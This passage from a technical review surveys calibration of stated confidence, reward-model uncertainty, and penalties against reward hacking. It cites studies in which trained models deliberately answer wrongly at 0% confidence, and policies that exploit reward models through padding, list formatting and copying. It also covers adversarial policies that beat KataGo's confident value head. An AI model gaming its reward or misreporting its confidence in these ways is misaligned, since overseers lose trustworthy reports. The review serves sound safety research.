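| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These averages weight every row equally, but most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably raise their average gap above 0.3. The stated probabilities have problems too. A won less often when the judge put its chances at about 69% than at about 43%, though this could be noise because each row has so few pairs.

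Landesberg also tested using uncertainty to choose cases for review. For each of 500 prompts, a judge scored four answers from 0 to 100 and chose the highest. On a quarter of the prompts, the system could replace that choice with the answer that had the best reference score. Picking those prompts at random gave an average quality of 0.798, and the best possible selection gave 0.836. Picking the prompts with the smallest margin between the top two scores gave 0.800, or 5% of the possible gain over random selection. Picking the prompts with the widest 95% intervals from the judge gave 0.808, or 26%. On 150 held-out prompts, picking by interval width achieved 25% of the possible gain.

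The margin was a weak baseline because it was nearly always zero. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and the top scores tied on 99% of the prompts. Scoring every answer five times cut the ties to 29%. The standard deviation of those scores worked about as well for routing as the intervals did, but took five times as many calls.

The intervals were badly calibrated, with only 74% coverage at a stated 95%. They were still useful, mostly because their width tracked the size of mistakes. Width barely correlated with whether the judge chose wrongly (0.08), but among the wrong choices it had a correlation of 0.34 with the quality lost. A developer who checked only the AUROC for errors would have missed most of that benefit.

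On mathematics problems, the width's correlation with the gain from review was 0.13, half its value on the chatbot prompts. The reference scores also represented a reviewer who never makes mistakes, so a human reviewer would add less.

### Training a model to state honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a lucky guess worth as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

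$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so honest confidence gives the highest expected score. That score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an average score of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27.

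RLCR's reward also follows from a deferral problem. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining to answer earns $2t-1$, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. If the system submits the answer whenever $q$ is at least $t$, the average payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is $2qy - q^2$, which is RLCR's reward rearranged. RLCR therefore in effect trains a model to be useful however much effort review turns out to take. Wu and colleagues also tried putting $t$ in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer, but its refusal rate hardly changed with $t$.

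Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The first four rows of the table show confidence for the same answers, which came from a model trained with the ordinary reward. The new tasks are six other question-answering datasets.

| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | New tasks: AUROC | New tasks: ECE |
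|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier, also 7 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. Its clearest advantage was in ranking answers on new tasks. Its ECE on those tasks was still large, at 0.21, so a threshold set on familiar questions could fail on new ones.

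The answer's token probability was poorly calibrated, and Damani and colleagues describe it as a poor baseline, but it ranked HotpotQA answers better than any other confidence source. It would have been a good choice on that dataset for a fixed review budget, where only the ranking matters.

RLCR's advantage was smaller after training on mathematics. The separate classifier ranked mathematics answers better (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), and the two were close on new tasks. Adding a short phase of supervised training on written uncertainty analyses raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 as well, but its accuracy on new tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

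The reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

If the confidence penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score best by answering wrongly on purpose. With a Brier penalty and no correctness reward, it can avoid all loss by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the correctness reward stays but the penalty doubles, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$ on average. That is negative when $p$ is below one half, so on any question it would probably get wrong, the model scores higher with a deliberately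 wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns zero.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models do learn this. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training with different rewards. DeepMath is a set of difficult math problems, and the HotpotQA questions again have some paragraphs missing.

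| Reward | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell further with the logarithmic penalty, under which failing deliberately gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 65%. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer checking only calibration would miss this, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

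Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' errors mostly shifted in the intended direction. An overseer might prefer underconfidence, which leads to unnecessary reviews instead of missed errors. But with the most cautious reward, accuracy on hard DeepMath problems fell to 29.2%, even though that reward gives the model no reason to fail on purpose.

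Training on written feedback avoids this incentive. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare a model's answer with a reference solution and explain whether the stated confidence was too high or too low. They then trained the model on critiques of 2,000 answers. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, calibration error fell from 0.261 to 0.176 on multi-step factual questions and from 0.480 to 0.432 on altered mathematics problems, but it did not fall on single-step factual questions. The AUROC on the mathematics problems was still 0.328 after training, so the model tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and deferring its least confident answers would have been worse than deferring at random.

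### Does a trained head have the same weaknesses?

Models tend to write round numbers, which causes ties, and a finer scale does not fix this. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of possible scores from 9 to 99, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely score tied rose from 17% to 20%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training with a reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model already writes some of the time. A trained head largely avoids this problem because its mean can take any value between its lowest and highest bins.

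The wording of the request also matters. Zong and colleagues asked models either how uncertain the question was or how confident they were in their answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions, asking about uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.507, while asking about confidence gave 0.612. On open-ended questions, asking about uncertainty generally gave better calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) observes that a confidence stated before reasoning cannot take account of how the reasoning went. A head has no question to reword, but irrelevant changes to its input, such as the order of two answers, could still shift its prediction.

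Both methods suffer from overconfidence, which Park and colleagues found in the process reward models they tested. In language models, training after pretraining seems to be one cause, since pretrained models are often better calibrated than the assistants developers make from them. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the pretrained model's predictions to correct the assistant's predictions without any labelled answers. This cut the assistant's calibration error by more than 40% on common multiple-choice benchmarks.

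The option to misreport is more specific to stated confidence. The same model writes both the answer and the confidence, so it can raise its reward by giving a wrong answer, as it did under the doubled penalty. A critic does not choose the answer, and its loss depends only on its prediction.

Stated confidences can also contradict each other. Damani and colleagues added up a model's confidence in several answers to the same question, at most one of which could be correct. On new tasks the totals often exceeded 100%, even after RLCR. A categorical head over a fixed list of answers cannot have this problem, because its probabilities always sum to 1.

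Neither method avoids the limit that Bengs and colleagues identified, because RLCR's expected reward also depends only on the chance that the answer is right, not on how reliable the model's estimate of that chance is.

### Stated confidence against probes and critics

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a frozen model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. It is similar to a value head but does not change the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe beat stated confidence on every metric when both were tested on the same sampled answers. One model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.661 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The probe, trained on a different factual dataset, transferred well to some other factual questions and less well to SimpleQA. On mathematics, it still ranked answers, but its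 probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested. On recall and logical reasoning, the probes nearly halved the calibration error and raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. Sarfati and colleagues found much lower calibration error with probes on forecasting questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a separately calibrated measure. That measure also better predicted which questions the models later declined to answer.

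Most of these comparisons favour the probe, because it is trained for the task and the model has no training in stating its confidence. RLCR does train the model to state its confidence, and it clearly beat the probe that Damani and colleagues tested, which read the last layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found the best signal about 60% to 65% of the way through the network, and results on new datasets got worse towards the output. A probe on a middle layer might therefore have come closer to RLCR.

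Wu and colleagues ran the nearest test of an actual value head, using a critic's estimate at the last token of an answer as the confidence in that answer. They call this a strong baseline, and it needs no extra training when the developer already has a critic. Their critic predicted a single number. Because an answer is either right or wrong, a categorical critic could do better only by estimating the mean more accurately. Attaching the value head to a middle layer, instead of the usual last layer, may be a more promising change.

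## Does the signal survive when a policy is trained against it?

Training a model (the policy) to earn a high predicted reward shifts it towards answers that score well, including those whose quality the reward model overestimates. If training also penalizes uncertainty, the policy gets the most reward from answers that the reward model confidently overestimates. An uncertainty score that ranked errors well on ordinary data can therefore fail on the trained policy's answers.

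Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 1,000 and scores those answers above all others. This hardly affects its accuracy or calibration on a random sample. But a system that generates 1,000 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling, will return an overrated answer 63% of the time. Suppose the head assigns high uncertainty to nine in ten of the overrated answers, and a penalty rules those out. The failure rate falls to 10% with 1,000 answers but returns to 63% with 10,000, so the penalty lets the system sample ten times as many answers before it fails as often.

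Researchers call this failure reward hacking or overoptimisation. Its usual sign is that the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls.

### A value head that was sure of lost games

KataGo is a superhuman Go program with a value head that predicts whether it will win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained opponents specifically to beat it. One of them won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs can beat that opponent. In the games KataGo lost, its value head typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss.

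A predicted chance of 99% has a variance of 0.0099, against a maximum of 0.25. A rule that defers when the variance exceeds 0.05 would not have deferred until it was too late to help. The opponent's value head was less confident, and its estimates changed more slowly.

Nobody rewarded the opponent for keeping KataGo confident. But KataGo uses its value head to choose moves, so it tends to avoid dangers that the head detects. An opponent that wins anyway has probably found dangers that the head misses, which would explain why KataGo's errors were so confident.

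Searching more continuations before each move made KataGo's judgement of decisive positions more accurate, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later tested extra training on known weaknesses, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different network architecture as defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The defended programs did well against old opponents but lost to newly trained ones. After the nine rounds, a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation won 81% of games.

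The result for the new architecture counts against using ensembles. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program plays only against itself. If so, two value heads with quite different networks could confidently agree on the same wrong answer.

Value networks can also be badly wrong without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a textbook problem with two rare patterns that a network misjudged. Its inaccurate estimates included a value of 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper suggests that such patterns are too uncommon in the training data. Training a policy against a value head amounts to a systematic search for such errors.

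### A pessimistic reward

The usual remedy is to lower an answer's reward when the reward model is unsure about it. If $r$ is the uncertain reward and $t$ is a positive number that sets the degree of caution, one such correction is

$$\tilde r = -t \log E\left[e^{-r/t}\right]$$

The exponential gives low rewards extra weight. If $r$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/t + \sigma^2/(2t^2)}$, so

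$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2t}$$

With $t = 0.5$, the score of an answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 falls to 1.0, while the score of an answer with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.2 falls only to 1.46, so the second answer ranks higher. The first ranks higher again once $t$ exceeds 0.96, so the choice of $t$ matters as much as the uncertainty estimate.

A categorical head can use the exact formula, because the expectation is a sum over its bins. This matters when the distribution is lopsided. The rare disaster and the rare jackpot from the earlier table both have mean 10 and variance 9, so with $t = 3$ the bell-curve formula gives 8.5 for both. The exact formula gives 7.1 for the disaster and 9.3 for the jackpot.

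Penalizing spread helps only if spread measures the right kind of uncertainty. In a head trained on human ratings, spread mostly reflects disagreement among raters, so the penalty would steer the policy away from contested answers and could fail to discourage confident errors.

### Which derivation gives a minus sign?

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction from the standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). That objective is the predicted reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the original model's. The paper derives the correction in two ways, which give it opposite signs.

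The Bayesian derivation treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the chance that an answer is optimal and averages it over the uncertain reward. This gives an adjusted reward of $\beta \log E[e^{r/\beta}]$, which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ if the reward is normally distributed. Uncertainty *raises* the adjusted reward because a surprisingly high reward adds more to the average than an equally surprising low one takes away. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two answers above would get 3.0 and 1.54, so the uncertain answer's advantage would grow.

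The robust derivation assumes an adversary who can shift the reward distribution but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If the distribution is normal, the adversary's best move is to lower the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$, which incurs a penalty of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. Adding this penalty to the lowered mean gives $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the pessimistic formula with $t = \beta$.

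Hahami and colleagues state both signs correctly in the body of the paper, but their abstract and conclusion merge the two results into one expression with a ± sign. This could suggest to a reader that the Bayesian argument supports a penalty, when it supports a bonus. The case for a penalty rests on the adversarial assumption that optimisation will push the policy towards the reward model's errors. They report no experiments, and they note that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty.

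### What ensembles could and could not prevent

The pessimistic formula also covers older rules for combining several reward models. It approaches their average score as $t$ grows and their lowest score as $t$ shrinks towards zero. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators in labelling the data for ensembles of five smaller reward models. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

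With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

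The penalty is hard to set from theory. Coste and colleagues found that a variance weight of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling, whereas the theoretical weight, $1/(2\beta)$, is 50 when $\beta = 0.01$. If two ensemble members score an answer 1 and 2, the variance is 0.5, and the bell-curve formula gives 1.5 − 25 = −23.5. The exact formula gives 1.01. Hahami and colleagues point out that the bell-curve version becomes too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small, but they still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because these reveal little about a distribution's shape. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

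Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. As a policy was trained against one of the models, their rankings of its answers diverged, especially between models with different pretraining, so disagreement does rise as a policy moves away from ordinary data.

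Ensembles improved the results. On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. But these ensembles averaged their members' scores, and averaging usually did as well, or nearly as well, as subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from cancelling individual errors, not from penalising uncertainty.

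Eisenstein and colleagues also found five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not stop. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members gave higher rewards to these changes, so the hacking could not be detected from disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

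Adding members to an ensemble averages out their individual errors but not the ones they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for trained policies, which converge on whatever the ensemble's shared bias favours. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise describes disagreement as unable to detect errors that all judges share.

### PURM: a penalty based on overlap

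Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a single distributional head in actual policy training. Their model, PURM, predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer and learns them from ordinary comparisons. It does not penalise the standard deviation directly. Its uncertainty score $u$ is the average overlap between the answer's reward distribution and those of other recent answers. For two bell curves, the overlap is

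$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{s}}\; e^{-d^2/(4s)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two means and $s$ is the sum of the two variances.

The policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, receives $\mu - 10u$ as its reward. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers against GPT-4o's. The table shows each policy's peak win rate and when it occurred. Before training, the win rate was 14.6%.

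| Reward model | Step of the peak | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, variance penalty | 896 | 47.8% |
| Several heads on one model (BRME) | 832 | 40.7% |
| Extra training data against spurious cues (RRM) | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

PURM's peak came 50% later in training than the standard model's and was 5.6 points higher, but performance still declined afterward. Its lead over the ensembles in training length is small. All the peaks fall on multiples of 64, so the researchers probably evaluated the policies every 64 steps, which would put 960 only one evaluation after 896. The higher win rate is the stronger result, though it depends on one language-model judge.

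Penalising the raw standard deviation did worse than penalising overlap. Sun and colleagues argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from the others. This is a problem for preventing reward hacking, because an answer with an unusually high predicted reward also lies far from the others. If the other answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an answer with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has an overlap of 0.88 and loses 8.8 points, but one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation loses only 1.4. The penalty therefore increases the advantage of a confidently overrated answer. It does more to restrain an uncertain one, which loses 5.2 points if it has mean 4 and standard deviation 3.

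The penalty weight also needs tuning. With no penalty, the policy did about as well as with the standard reward model, and with a weight of 50 it failed to learn a stable strategy.

### UARM: smaller updates for uncertain answers

UARM, the quantile method from Pan and colleagues that did best at selecting reliable ratings, also comes with a training rule. It modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. UARM converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the real variation in quality, $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$, and sets the advantage to

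$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A padded answer with heavy formatting gets a reward of 20, a good answer gets 8, and the group mean is 9. GRPO gives these two answers advantages of +1.66 and −0.15, so training reinforces the bad answer and discourages the good one. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the other three. UARM then cuts the padded answer's advantage to +0.38, but the good answer gets −0.20 because the formula still uses the inflated mean of 9. UARM's weight can shrink an advantage but never reverse its sign, so training still favours the padded answer, only more slowly.

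Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments measure only prediction errors on fixed datasets. They leave wider tests in policy training to future work and warn that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable. It is therefore unknown how much UARM delays or reduces reward hacking.

### When caution costs more than it saves

A penalty can also limit real improvements. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained 40 small policies with a KL penalty that grows with the reward's uncertainty, and compared them with ordinary policies that had drifted equally far from the original model. A larger reward model gave the original model an average score of 0.19, the uncertainty-penalized policies 0.22 and the ordinary policies 0.34. The variance was 0.012 for the uncertainty-penalized policies and 0.06 for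 the ordinary ones.

Banerjee and Gopalan describe the cautious method as more stable, and they prove that under their assumptions it is less likely to end up worse than the original model. However, their own figures suggest that it is more likely to do so. If the scores were normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would fall below the original model's score of 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The cautious policies' scores vary less, but their average is so close to 0.19 that more of them would fall below it.

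Results in simple environments look much better. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards reduced reward-hacking incidents in grid worlds by 93.6%. A grid world has few situations, so a policy has far fewer chances to find confident errors than a language model does.

### Keeping the reward model accurate

Another approach is to correct the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it every few updates on the existing comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy is likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't supply information about answers missing from the data, so the reward model would still need new labels if the policy started producing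 a new kind of bad answer.

A signal can stay calibrated under some optimisation, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is good evidence of this. It used a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and checked that probability against an answer key throughout training. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, the probabilities stayed close to the policy's true accuracy, and the average reward never exceeded it. However, the policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks had definite answers. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong. These groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from, and so little pressure to exploit the judge.

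### Penalise uncertainty or keep it for review?

A developer can subtract an uncertainty score from the reward during training, or use the score only to choose answers for human review. Subtracting it trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model overrates and the uncertainty score doesn't flag. If the score is used only for review, the policy still learns to exploit the reward model, but training doesn't specifically favor answers with low uncertainty scores.

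The example from the start of this section shows the trade-off. One answer in 1,000 is overrated, and the score flags 90% of those. The table assumes that the flagged and unflagged overrated answers have equally high rewards.

| Answers generated per prompt | Penalty: overrated, no warning | Review: overrated, flagged | Review: overrated, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
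| 1,000 | 9.5% | 57% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 90% | 10% |

With little optimisation, the penalty is clearly better than keeping the score for review, because it misses about as many bad answers and creates no work for reviewers. With heavy optimisation, the penalty fails without warning. The score kept for review still catches 90% of the overrated answers, but by then nearly every answer is overrated and reviewers have more flagged answers than they can check. The developer would at least see from this overload that training should stop.

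In practice, a score kept out of training can also fail if the same gap in the data causes both the overestimate and the false confidence, as KataGo's value head did. The separation also disappears if developers train on the reviewers' corrections or pick the policy version with the fewest flags, since both select for answers the score doesn't flag.

None of the experiments described here compares the two uses of the same score. Xu and colleagues came closest with a router that replaced uncertain rewards with a stronger judge's verdicts during training, but they compared it with random routing, not with a penalty. Even the effect of a penalty by itself is often unclear. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a ranking system trained with an ensemble and a small disagreement penalty, acknowledges that its tests do not isolate the penalty's effect.

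A developer could penalise one score in training and keep a different one for review. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with separate pretraining rated the selected answers much lower than the model that had selected them did, which suggests taking the second score from such a model. Simple counts are also worth keeping, because a rise in list-formatted answers from 8% to 50% is easy to see without any estimate of uncertainty.
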